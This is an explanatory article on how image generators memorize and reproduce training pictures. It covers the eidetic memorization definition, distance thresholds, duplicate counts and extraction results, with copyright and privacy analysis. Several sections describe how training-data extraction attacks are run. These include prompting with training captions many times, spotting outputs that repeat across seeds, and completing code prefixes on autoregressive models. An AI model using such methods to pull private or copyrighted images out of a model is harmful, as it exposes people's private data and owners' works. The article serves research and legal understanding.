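# Eidetic memorization in image generators: what a near-copy test shows about copyright and privacy

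## What does it mean for an image generator to memorize a picture?

An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL·E, is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Developers train these programs on enormous collections of captioned pictures, most of them from the web. The pictures they generate are usually new, but sometimes the program returns one that already existed. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, gave Stable Diffusion only the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz. It returned her Wikipedia portrait, grainier and slightly shifted but plainly the same photograph. The training data included that portrait with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz".

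Carlini and colleagues proposed a strict test for memorization, which they call eidetic memorization. Under this test, a model has memorized a training picture only if someone can extract a near copy of it from the model and the training data contains few close duplicates of it. People have since cited the test in arguments about copyright and privacy, though it was not designed to decide questions about either.

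### How a diffusion model learns and draws

Most research on memorized pictures concerns diffusion models, the design behind Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. (Some other generators predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words.) A diffusion model is, at bottom, a noise remover. During training, a program takes one picture, picks at random how badly to spoil it, and mixes in that much static. If x is the picture and ε the static, the spoiled version is

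x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where a lies between 1 and 0. At a = 1 the picture is intact, and at a = 0 only static remains. A neural network, which is a very large adjustable formula, receives the spoiled picture, its caption and the degree of spoiling, and estimates the static. The program measures the squared error of that estimate and nudges the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, so that the error shrinks a little. Then it moves on to another picture. Because the captions come along with the pictures, the network also picks up relationships between words and appearances, as Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, explain.

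To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, treats the user's prompt as if it were a caption, and has the network remove a little of the noise at a time until a clean image is left. The static comes from a random number generator, and the number that starts the generator is called the seed. One prompt with a hundred seeds ordinarily gives a hundred different pictures, so if many seeds lead to nearly the same image, the model is probably reproducing something from its training data. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in which Stable Diffusion, prompted with a German headline about Sylvester Stallone, produced the same picture whatever the seed.

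Nothing in the training procedure prevents a network from memorizing a single picture. The training error falls as the network predicts the static added to a picture more accurately, and a network that has in effect stored the picture can do that very well. The U.S. Copyright Office similarly observed in a pre-publication report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), that training does not seem to confine generative models to abstract patterns. The network's size does limit memorization. The version of Stable Diffusion that Carlini and colleagues studied has 890 million weights and learned from 160 million pictures, or between five and six weights per picture. It cannot store its whole training set, so it mostly has to capture what many pictures have in common, though it can still store a few of them.

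### Why the same picture turns up thousands of times

The few pictures a model memorizes are most likely to be ones that recur in its training data, and web collections contain many repeats. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a family of datasets that pair image addresses with captions and were built by automated scraping. A publicity still or a shop's product photograph may appear on hundreds of websites, and the scraper collects it from each. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of several training sets, found the same image hosted at different addresses in LAION's English-language set. It also found one address listed 27,162 times, which led to a blank white image on a website for computer drivers. Older research collections of 60,000 images were small enough for people to curate by hand. Lee and colleagues point out that practitioners have no effective way to know everything in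 the newer datasets.

Comparing two billion images pixel by pixel is impractical, so Webster and colleagues compared compressed numerical summaries of them and flagged roughly 700 million, about a third of the set, as duplicates. About 9% of those flags were wrong, and the method also misses some real duplicates, so the figure is only a good estimate. One picture that Stable Diffusion copied appeared more than 5,000 times in the set.

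Each time a picture is repeated in the training data, the model trains on the same details again. Carlini and colleagues, citing earlier research, described duplicated examples as orders of magnitude more likely to be memorized, and they searched for copies of those pictures first. But a picture can be heavily duplicated without being memorized, or memorized despite having few duplicates. Webster and colleagues found heavily duplicated images that Stable Diffusion did not copy, and they suspected that a distinctive caption, or variety among the captions of the duplicates, also plays a part. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developer had removed duplicates before training, reproduced almost none of the roughly fifty heavily repeated pictures the researchers had singled out, but still copied others from elsewhere in the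 data. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces part of the problem to how software converts the prompt into numbers before the image network receives it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, because researchers can inspect its training data. Newer diffusion models still need systematic study, according to *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026).

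### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Everyday talk about models "memorizing" doesn't distinguish what a model contains from what it does on a given occasion. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), a law review essay by a computer scientist and a lawyer, separates the two.

A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from its weights, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of that piece. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. Regurgitation that the user deliberately brings about is called extraction. If a designer asks for a film star on a red carpet and unknowingly receives an agency's photograph, the model has regurgitated the photograph. If a researcher feeds in training captions hundreds of times to get a copy, and succeeds, that is extraction.

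Memorization happens during training, so a model can hold a picture that nobody has yet extracted. A failed extraction may only mean that the researcher tried the wrong prompts. The absence of near copies in public use is also weak evidence that a model has memorized nothing, because a company can compare each output with a database of protected works and block the matches without changing the weights.

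A near copy is evidence that a model stored a picture in its weights during training only if the system did not get the picture some other way. For example, a user may have uploaded it, or the system may have fetched it from a website while answering.

Litigants fight over this vocabulary because it bears on who is responsible. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over ChatGPT's reproduction of its articles, OpenAI answered that the newspaper had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. On that account, the copying starts with the user's prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann disagree, because a prompt can produce a near copy only if training has already put the material in the model. They take no position on who should win.

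### Three places where copying can happen

Copyright owners can object to the copying done to build a model as well as to the model's output. The Copyright Office's 2025 report describes this copying, which begins well before a model exists. To assemble a training set, developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert their formats and make filtered subsets. They copy the set again onto fast storage for training, and the training program loads the works in batches. Most commenters agreed, or did not dispute, that collecting and preparing the data in this way involves the owner's exclusive right to reproduce the work.

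The model's weights may also contain a copy. If a model can generate a near copy of a training picture unaided, its weights must hold that picture in some form, though whether this makes them a copy in the legal sense is contested. Finally, the image that reaches the user may be a copy. The Office considers near-exact replicas of film stills, for example, likely to infringe.

A test for near copies is relevant to the weights and the output. It doesn't help with the collection of training data, because a developer who downloads ten million photographs has copied them even if the finished model never reproduces one. One organisation can compile the data, another can train the model, and a third can download the weights and build an app for customers who write the prompts. Cooper and Grimmelmann count eight stages between the making of a work and the finished system, and decisions at one stage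 can change the legal position of someone at another.

### What a copyright owner has to prove

In *Feist* (1991), a case about telephone directories, the US Supreme Court set out two requirements for copyright infringement: the plaintiff must own a valid copyright, and the defendant must have copied original parts of the work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, split the second requirement in two in *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020), a dispute over the opening of "Stairway to Heaven". The defendant must have in fact copied the work, and must have taken too much of it. The checklist below adds access and defences.

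- The plaintiff owns copyright in an original work, and in a photograph that covers choices such as angle, lighting and timing, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 42*.
- The defendant had access to the work, meaning a real opportunity to see or use it.
- The defendant copied the work and did not arrive at something similar independently.
- The result is substantially similar to the original, which means that it takes enough protected expression, as opposed to ideas, facts and stock elements.
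- No defence excuses the copying, the chief one being fair use, under which a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

Access matters only as evidence of copying. A plaintiff with no direct evidence can instead show access together with close similarity. Access is seldom hard to prove when a model's training list is public. The difficult issue is often fair use, which the defendant must prove.

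In the first copyright class action against image-generation companies, artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. Arguments on whether the judge can decide the case without a trial have been postponed to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

### The photographer and the person in the photograph

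A near copy of a portrait can give the photographer and the person pictured quite different complaints. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture, "even if it is a photo of you", in the words of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Photography & Copyright* (2019). If the photographer took it as part of a job, the employer owns the copyright, as the Office's *What Photographers Should Know about Copyright* explains. Either way, sitting for a portrait doesn't give you a share of the copyright. In the Ninth Circuit case *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), for example, the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik sued the tattooist Kat Von D over a tattoo of Miles Davis that she based on his photograph. A panel upheld the jury's verdict for Von D in January 2026, but the court has since agreed to rehear the case, as Maddrey (2026) reported in June in *Rare Full Court Rehearing Granted in Copyright Case*.

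The person in the picture has an interest in privacy, a word that covers both privacy harm and data protection. Privacy harm happens to a person, as when strangers learn of her illness or a former partner gets hold of a picture and humiliates her with it. Data protection law sets duties for those who handle information about people. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to collect, store or otherwise use personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A company that gathers recognisable holiday photos without such a ground breaks the regulation even if nobody ever looks at them.

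Harm can also occur without a breach, because the regulation exempts purely personal and household activity. Someone who shares an embarrassing old photograph of a cousin in a family group chat may hurt the cousin without breaching the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice distinguished harm from breach in 2023, when it held in a case against the Austrian postal service that a claimant must have suffered damage, not just a breach, to have a right to compensation.

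The Lotz portrait is a good test of these distinctions because it is about as clear a near copy as anyone has published, yet neither the photographer nor the sitter has an obvious grievance. The photograph carries a Creative Commons licence that allows redistribution on conditions, and Carlini and colleagues chose to print pictures only of public figures who had knowingly put their images online. LAION also contains medical images of several patients, which nobody meant to publish, and a near copy of one of those would give the patient an obvious grievance. A new, recognisable picture of a patient might do so too, even if it matched no training image closely enough to count as a near copy.

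Does a near copy prove that someone has committed a legal wrong or been harmed? And if nobody can get a near copy out of a model, does that rule out both?

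## What exactly is eidetic memorization?

Eidetic memory, or photographic memory, is the ability to recall something after seeing it only once. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) borrowed the word "eidetic" for a study of text, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. A language model has to memorize a lot just to work, beginning with how words are spelled. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, supplied a correct postcode when given the start of an address on Main Street in San Francisco, and few people would call that a leak. But it also produced one person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, which appeared in only a few documents on the web. The researchers wanted a definition that would cover the second kind of result but not the first.

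### From text to pictures

Their definition has two parts. A string of text is extractable if there are some opening words after which the model's most likely continuation is that string. The string is k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and also appears in at most k of the training documents. With s for the string and X for the training set, the second condition reads

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

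The number k is how many documents contain a given string, so a phone number that appears ten times on one web page and nowhere else still has a k of 1. A smaller k means stronger eidetic memorization, but there is no particular value at which it becomes worrying. The postcode of a city could have a small or large k, depending on how many pages mention it.

The researchers pointed out a loophole in their own definition. Many language models will repeat a sentence on request, so under a literal reading they "know" every sentence there is. Banning exact repetition doesn't help, because a user can ask for the sentence in lower case instead. The researchers avoided the problem in practice by using only short prompts. Work on text still relies on the definition. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) applies it to passages that each occur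 once in the training data.

A definition of memorization for pictures cannot require an exact match. A language model builds text from a fixed list of word fragments, so it can reproduce a paragraph letter for letter. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the size at which Carlini and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion, consists of 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel. Two such pictures can look identical and still differ slightly in most of those numbers. Just saving a picture as a JPEG changes many of them. Carlini (2025) told lawyers in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that a model will almost certainly never reproduce an image pixel for pixel.

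Exact matching is also inadequate for counting duplicates in the training set. *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of memorization in image-recognition networks, treats only bit-for-bit copies as unambiguous duplicates. It argues that re-encoded, resized and slightly cropped versions should count too, but that two photographs of the same painting, or neighbouring frames of a video, are harder to classify.

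### The two definitions

Carlini and colleagues therefore replaced "the same" with "close enough" in both parts of the definition when they turned to image models in 2023. Their two definitions come to this:

- **Extraction.** A training picture x is extractable from a model if some efficient algorithm, which has access to the model but does not receive x, produces a picture x̂ with ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ.
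- **Eidetic memorization.** The picture x is (k, ℓ, δ)-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and at most k pictures in the training set lie within distance δ of it.

Here ℓ measures how different two pictures are, and δ is the largest difference at which they count as the same. Since x is at distance zero from itself, it counts toward k, so k = 1 means that the training set holds no near copy of x besides x itself.

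The algorithm has to be efficient because a program that generated random pixels for long enough would eventually produce any picture. It must not receive x because it could then simply return x, much as a language model can repeat a sentence on request. It may, however, receive the caption. In the experiments on Stable Diffusion, the procedure used the captions of training pictures as prompts, and the researchers used the pictures themselves only afterwards to check the results.

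An outsider might not know the captions, and Carlini and colleagues presented this approach as a way to measure the worst case. In some sensitive settings, such as annotated medical scans, captions may follow a format that is easy to guess. Researchers studying text models had already faced the same difficulty. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes k-eidetic memorization as less useful when researchers prompt a model with its own training data, and instead measures how much of a passage they must supply before the model continues it correctly. A caption reveals much less than an excerpt does, since it isn't part of the picture.

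Carlini and colleagues allowed the algorithm to use only prompts in ordinary words, which make up a negligible fraction of the possible inputs. Image-editing tools already do something similar to searching all inputs. In a process called inversion, they take a target picture and look for a list of numbers that makes the generator produce something close to it. Inversion works even for pictures the model never trained on, so its success shows how flexible the generator is but doesn't show what it has memorized.

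Taken literally, the wording still has a gap. For any picture, a program could have that picture written into it and so never need to "receive" it. This causes no problem as long as researchers choose their procedure without using the picture they hope to find.

### The distance and the two thresholds

The definitions leave ℓ open. For most purposes Carlini and colleagues used the Euclidean distance, scaled for the size of the picture:

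ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here a and b are the two pictures, each written out as a list of d numbers. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding entries. If the values run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, the distance ranges from 0 for identical pictures to 1 for complete opposites, as between an all-black picture and an all-white one.

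The definition has one threshold, but the experiments on Stable Diffusion used two. A generated picture counted as extracted if it lay within 0.15 of a training picture. To count duplicates within the training set, the researchers used a stricter threshold of 0.1. They found that this caught almost all small corruptions, such as compression or slight changes in brightness and contrast, with very few false matches. For comparison, saving a picture as a JPEG at quality 50 moves it by about 0.02 on average.

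The researchers took their distance measure from *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022), in which Balle, Cherubin and Hayes studied how much of a single training example an attacker could rebuild from a trained model. Balle and colleagues called the choice of distance and threshold "a policy question" that depends on the application, and thought the threshold should capture the smallest leak that would cause the person concerned significant harm. They gave the example of a car's number plate, which may be legible in a reconstruction even if the background is all wrong.

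The 0.15 threshold has a different justification. Carlini and colleagues looked at every picture that met it and confirmed that each was a near copy. So for this model and this search, a distance under 0.15 was good evidence of copying, though they also found some pictures beyond 0.15 that a person would call near copies. The threshold doesn't show where harm begins, nor was it chosen for that purpose.

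### The portrait of Anne Graham Lotz

The Lotz portrait is a photograph from October 2008, credited to AnGeL Ministries, the organisation that Lotz founded. Her first name is Anne, but the training caption and the prompt, "Ann Graham Lotz", both spell it "Ann".

Those three words don't describe her pose, her clothes, the lighting or the background, yet the generated picture matches the photograph in all of them. The distance between the two images is 0.031, which is a typical error of about eight steps per value on the 0 to 255 scale that image files commonly use. This distance is a little more than JPEG compression would cause and about a fifth of the 0.15 threshold. Carlini has since argued that chance cannot produce such a match, and that the model must have a picture of her stored somewhere inside it.

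That makes the portrait extractable. Whether it is eidetically memorized depends on how many duplicates the training set holds and which value of k you accept. Carlini and colleagues published no duplicate count for this portrait, but most of the pictures they extracted had at least a hundred duplicates. The best-known example of eidetic memorization in an image model may therefore be a picture that appeared many times in the training set, although "photographic memory" suggests remembering something after seeing it once.

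The photograph's Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 3.0, lets anyone adapt it, even commercially, but requires them to credit the source, link to the licence and indicate any changes. Stable Diffusion returns the picture without any of this information, so a user who published the result would not know there was anyone to credit.

### Three invented cases

The distance is an average over the whole frame, and averages can disagree badly with the eye. Suppose two pictures match exactly except over a fraction p of the frame, where every value differs by the same amount c. The formula then shrinks to

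ℓ₂ = √(p · c²) = c√p

If someone lightens a photograph so that every value rises by 0.1, then p is 1 and c is 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. The two pictures count as the same at the 0.15 threshold and, just barely, at 0.1. This is right because anyone would recognise the second picture as a slightly washed-out version of the first.

A generated picture can contain a company's logo, accurate to the last pixel, and still not count as a near copy. Suppose the logo sits in a square a third as wide and a third as high as the frame, so it fills one ninth of the picture. If the other eight ninths differ from the training picture by 0.3, the distance is 0.3 × √(8/9), or about 0.28, which is nearly twice the 0.15 threshold. For the same reason, the test would miss the number plate that worried Balle and colleagues.

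Finally, suppose two photographers, working independently, each photograph a different kettle in the middle of a plain white background. The pictures agree on the white, which is 90% of the frame, and differ by 0.3 over the remaining 10%. The distance is 0.3 × √0.1, or about 0.095. This is below both thresholds, so the pictures count as the same by this measure, although neither photographer copied anything. The kettles could fill a quarter of the frame before the distance reached 0.15.

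So two images can be a low distance apart without copying, or a high distance apart even when one is a copy of the other. The distance between the lightened photograph and its original is almost the same as the distance between the two kettles, but only the photographs involve a copy.

### The trouble with blue skies

Carlini and colleagues ran into the kettle problem when they generated many pictures from one Stable Diffusion prompt and some counted as similar only because they shared a grey background. So they cut each picture into 16 square tiles, measured the distance between each pair of tiles in the same position, and kept the largest of the 16 distances. Two pictures then count as close only if every pair of tiles is close.

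The tiled distance removes false matches like the one between the kettle pictures. A square kettle filling 10% of the frame at its centre covers 40% of each of the four middle tiles. The distance in those tiles is 0.3 × √0.4, or about 0.19, so the pictures no longer match. Tiling doesn't detect a copied part such as the logo, because any tile that the logo doesn't reach still has a distance of 0.3.

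They used the tiled distance only to compare generated pictures with one another, to find prompts that repeatedly produced the same image. To decide whether a picture matched its training original, they used the plain distance. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this procedure as the canonical extraction attack on diffusion models.

The researchers faced a harder version of the problem when they trained small models on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of tiny photographs. These models take no prompts, so no caption connected a generated picture with a particular original, and the researchers had to compare about a million generated pictures with the entire training set. Even with a threshold of 0.05, nearly everything that matched was a plain blue sky or a green landscape. They tried other measures of similarity, including ones meant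 to track human perception, but none was reliable on this collection.

Their solution was to look at how unusual a match was. One generated sky lay 0.06 from the nearest training picture, but many other training pictures with blue skies were about as near. A picture that the model really had memorized lay slightly farther from its original, at 0.07, while almost all the other training pictures were more than 0.2 away. No single threshold can accept the second picture and reject the first. The researchers therefore divided the distance by a measure of how crowded the neighbourhood is:

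ℓ(x̂, x) = ℓ₂(x̂, x) / (α × the average distance from x̂ to its n nearest training pictures)

They set α to 0.5 and n to 50. A score of 1 then means that the generated picture is half as far from its closest match as it is, on average, from its 50 nearest neighbours. The sky scores 2 if all 50 of its neighbours are at a distance of about 0.06, and the memorized picture scores 0.7 if its neighbours' distances average 0.2. Other reasonable settings changed the number of extracted pictures by no more than 30%.

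Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SolidMark*, doubt that this solves the problem. They generated 5,000 pictures with models trained on CIFAR-10 and examined the ten that scored lowest on a version of the scaled distance. Most were blurry, nearly single-coloured images that reproduced no specific feature of any training picture. This is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because such models rarely produce memorized pictures, and even a perfect measure would probably have had to include some that aren't copies to find ten in so small a sample. The experiment still shows that being among the lowest scores means little until someone looks at the pictures.

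Scaling has another side effect, which matters more for collections scraped from the web. If a training picture has 49 close duplicates, any copy of it is close to all of them and scores about 2, like the sky. The scaled distance therefore suits a small collection with few repeats, but on LAION it would tend to miss heavily repeated pictures, which models are most likely to memorize.

### What the duplicate count is for

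The count k distinguishes images that appear once or twice in the training data from images that appear many times. If a hospital's scan of one patient appears once and the model reproduces it, the model reveals private information that only that record contained. Reproducing a famous film poster that appears five thousand times reveals nothing private. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues regarded memorization at low k as the most compelling practical risk to privacy.

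They added that a high k can still be a problem, for instance if the duplicated picture is under copyright. A high k also doesn't guarantee privacy. In the earlier study of GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues gave the example of a company whose private documents repeatedly mention an unreleased product, so the product's name has a high k but is still confidential. A low k doesn't strengthen a copyright claim, since a photographer whose picture appears once owns it just as a studio owns a poster that appears everywhere.

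The 2023 paper sets no upper limit on k. It describes memorization as likely to be problematic when k is a small fraction of the training data, which is a generous standard for a set of 160 million pictures. A hundred duplicates of one picture make up less than one in a million of the set, so the picture counts as rare even though the model has had a hundred chances to learn it.

Errors in the distance also cause errors in the count. Carlini and colleagues counted duplicates with the plain formula and a threshold of 0.1, and at that setting my two imaginary kettles would be duplicates of each other. A shop's unique product photograph could get a large k because of unrelated pictures on white backgrounds, and so look like a picture that the model had seen many times. Cropping can make k too small. Stable Diffusion trains on random square crops of pictures that are not square, so the researchers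 noted that a proper comparison has to try every possible alignment. A duplicate that a website has cropped or resized differently may also fall outside the threshold and not be counted.

Carlini made a related point about text. Some passages that a model memorized appeared word for word only once in the training data, but nearly identical passages might have appeared a million times without being counted.

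Some later researchers have dropped k, the limit on duplicates. Kriplani and colleagues call a training picture eidetically memorized whenever the model generates something within the threshold of it, however many duplicates it has. The Lotz portrait qualifies under this definition, but under the 2023 definition someone would first have to count its duplicates and choose a value for k. A figure for "eidetic memorization" can't be interpreted without knowing which definition it uses.

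### A deliberately narrow definition

Carlini and colleagues called their definition of extraction "intentionally conservative" compared with the privacy concerns people might have. For example, it excludes a new but perfectly recognisable picture of Barack Obama. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise treats near copying of the whole picture as the strictest definition of memorization, and distinguishes it from a broader one that includes pictures reassembled from memorized parts.

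Carlini has said the definition is strict because his concern was privacy. To warn a hospital against releasing a model trained on patients' records, he needed cases that nobody could dispute. He cared less about estimating how much a model memorizes on average. In his account, the definition misses many memorized pictures, but any picture it counts is definitely memorized.

The first half of that is right, as the logo shows. The second half is true of the published results but not of the formula alone, since the kettles and the skies pass it too. The Stable Diffusion results were solid because of the rest of the procedure. The researchers looked for prompts that gave nearly the same picture at least ten times in 500 attempts, compared the result with the training picture that belonged to the caption, and then inspected the matches by eye. Someone who applies the 0.15 threshold to a catalogue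 of product photographs without those other steps will mistake independently made pictures for copies.

In a footnote, the paper calls its definition of memorization "very restricted", covering only whether someone can induce a model to generate near copies of some training pictures with suitable prompts. It adds that technical and legal experts still debate whether this kind of memorization means that a network "contains" its training data. The researchers did not intend the definition to settle that debate, and in their conclusion they called for further work on definitions that come closer to what people mean by copying.

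## How often do image models reproduce training pictures, and what do the counts show?

The counts that lawyers and researchers quote most often come from one set of experiments. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues searched for near copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Imagen (a larger Google model that the public could not use), and small models they trained themselves. Researchers have since developed better search methods but have mostly used them on models of the same generation.

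### The search of Stable Diffusion

Trying every caption hundreds of times would have taken too much computation, so the researchers started with the most duplicated pictures. They used CLIP, an OpenAI network that turns a picture into a short list of numbers, to find near-duplicates in the training set. Then they took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures and had Stable Diffusion generate 500 images from each, 175 million in all. To save time, they removed the noise in fewer, larger steps, which is about ten times faster but gives slightly worse pictures.

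A program picked out the captions whose generated images repeatedly matched one another and ranked them by how close the match was. The researchers compared the results with the training pictures and found 94 within the 0.15 threshold. They also checked the thousand highest-ranked images by eye and found 13 more near copies that the distance test had missed, for a total of 107. The first 50 pictures in the ranking were all memorized.

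Of the extracted pictures, 58% mainly showed a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters. About 35% carried an explicit notice restricting their use. Another 61% had no notice of their own, but the hosting website's general copyright terms may cover them.

This search covered only heavily duplicated pictures, so the researchers ran a second one to look for memorized pictures that were unusual. They scored every training picture by its distance from its thousand nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, then tried to make Stable Diffusion reproduce the 10,000 most unusual. It reproduced none of them.

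### Imagen and the pictures that appeared once

Imagen has 2 billion weights, more than twice as many as Stable Diffusion, and Google trained it for longer on a smaller set of pictures. The researchers tried only its 1,000 most duplicated captions, again 500 times each, and found 23 memorized pictures. That is 2.3% of the captions tried, compared with 0.03% for Stable Diffusion (107 of 350,000).

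The two percentages can't be compared fairly, although the paper calls the difference significant. The Imagen sample covered only the thousand most duplicated pictures, where copying is most likely, while the Stable Diffusion sample covered the 350,000 most duplicated. Stable Diffusion's rate over its own top thousand could be well above 0.03%.

The search for unusual pictures gives a better comparison because the researchers used the same method on both models. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual training pictures, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none in 10,000. None of the three had a duplicate in the training set, which makes them the study's strongest cases of eidetic memorization. Because some of Imagen's training data is not public, the researchers chose not to print any of the pictures they extracted from it, so nobody outside Google can look at these three.

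### Small models, and an older kind of generator

The researchers trained 16 small diffusion models, each on a random half of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, and generated 65,536 images from each model. Using the scaled distance, they found copies of 1,280 different training pictures, or 2.5% of the collection. That total combines all 16 models, so it overstates how many pictures any one of them would reproduce. It also counts only near copies. Using membership inference, which tests only whether a picture was in the training data, the researchers could identify about 70% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

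They then compared diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators for most of the previous decade. A GAN has two networks, one that generates pictures and one that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The first network learns only from the second one's feedback, so it gets information about the training pictures indirectly, whereas a diffusion model learns directly from the pictures.

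The researchers took seven models that other people had trained on all of CIFAR-10 and generated a million images from each. The five GANs produced 49, 57, 70, 95 and 150 memorized pictures, and the two diffusion models produced 232 and 301. Models that made better pictures tended to copy more, but quality doesn't explain the whole gap between GANs and diffusion models, because the diffusion model with 301 copies and the GAN with 150 had the same score on the standard measure of image quality.

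GANs and diffusion models also tended to memorize the same pictures. One GAN, trained on half the collection, reproduced 361 pictures, and 244 of them were among the 1,280 that the researchers had extracted from diffusion models. If the models had memorized pictures at random, the overlap would have been about ten. Some pictures are easier to memorize than others, whatever the model's design.

### Counts on other and newer models

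A few months later, *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) presented a search method that needs much less computation. Stable Diffusion usually produces a blur when it removes all the noise in one step, but for a memorized caption the picture is already sharp. Webster checked the 2 million most duplicated captions for this early sharpness, ran the full process only on the most promising ones, and then tried those prompts on other models. He checked doubtful matches by hand and sorted the copies into groups. Some matched the caption's own picture, some matched a different training picture, and others, which he called template copies, matched a training picture except in one fixed area, such as the carpet in a furniture advertisement.

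| Model | Developer removed duplicates before training? | Copies of the caption's own picture | Copies of a different picture | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

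OpenJourney and Realistic Vision are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that other people trained further, and both still copy the pictures that the original had memorized. (Webster's text reports no exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2, but his table lists four.)

The Midjourney row is the closest thing to a published count for a commercial system, but it is based on little evidence. Webster typed about a hundred prompts by hand into Midjourney's chat interface, choosing ones that had looked promising on Stable Diffusion. Midjourney's training set is secret, so he could check the results only against LAION and would have missed any pictures memorized from elsewhere. The result still shows that a closed commercial product copied some of the same pictures as the open models.

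Midjourney has long since replaced version 4, and nobody has published a comparable count for any current commercial image generator. To make one, an outside researcher would need the training captions to use as prompts and the training pictures to compare with the results, but companies release neither.

Developers have run the test on their own models, but not in a way that fills this gap. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the technical paper on Stable Diffusion 3, repeats the 2023 search with 350,000 captions and 500 images for each. The developers searched small models with the design of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which they had trained to check their method of removing duplicates. The results are good evidence about duplicates, but they give no count for Stable Diffusion 3 itself. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), on a more recent model, describes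 a similar clean-up in which the developers discarded about 20% of their candidate pictures as near-duplicates, partly to reduce memorization. That figure doesn't show how many training pictures the finished model still reproduces.

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, studied generators that, unlike ordinary diffusion models, turn a picture into a sequence of codes and predict the codes in order. They extracted 698 training pictures from the largest version of a model called VAR, 36 from RAR and 5 from MAR. They started with 5,000 candidates for each model, so the success rate for VAR was about 14%.

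That is far above anything in the 2023 paper, but Kowalczuk and colleagues made the task much easier. They chose candidates by feeding each training picture into the model and measuring how well it predicted the picture's codes. Then they gave the model the first part of a candidate's codes and let it complete the rest, which the 2023 definition of extraction rules out. The results are still good evidence of memorization, because the researchers ran the same procedure on pictures that the models had not trained on, and the models reproduced none of them. The researchers also measured similarity differently, using SSCD, a network built to detect copied images. It gives copies a score near 1 and unrelated pictures a score near 0, and they required at least 0.75.

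All three are research models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They generate pictures from a category such as "goldfish", whereas a commercial generator uses a written prompt. Much recent work also uses models of this kind. *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026), for example, shows a model trained on ImageNet closely reproducing its training pictures, including their borders and watermarks. It presents these as examples from a stress test, not as a rate.

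For text-to-image models, researchers still rely on Webster's list of memorized prompts. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (October 2026), Joo, Kim and colleagues tested a way of preventing copies on 500 memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and then on DeepFloyd IF. But *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* reports that only 86 of the 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 reliably produce a near copy of one particular picture whatever the seed.

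*Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) reports that researchers found few verified examples of pictures memorized by SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023. To include SDXL in their tests, they trained it on 51 pairs of prompts and pictures from Webster's list so that it would memorize them. This is a reasonable way to test a remedy, but it doesn't measure how much SDXL had memorized before this training.

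### What makes a model memorize a picture

Duplication in the training data is the cause with the most evidence, some of it from controlled experiments. Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the collection, and trained again. The number of copied pictures fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expected a bigger effect on large web collections, where copying and duplication were more closely correlated, and the Stable Diffusion 3 developers found one. The developers compared two test models of the same design, one trained on data with only exact duplicates removed and the other on data with near-duplicates removed too. The search found about a fifth as many suspected copies in the second model.

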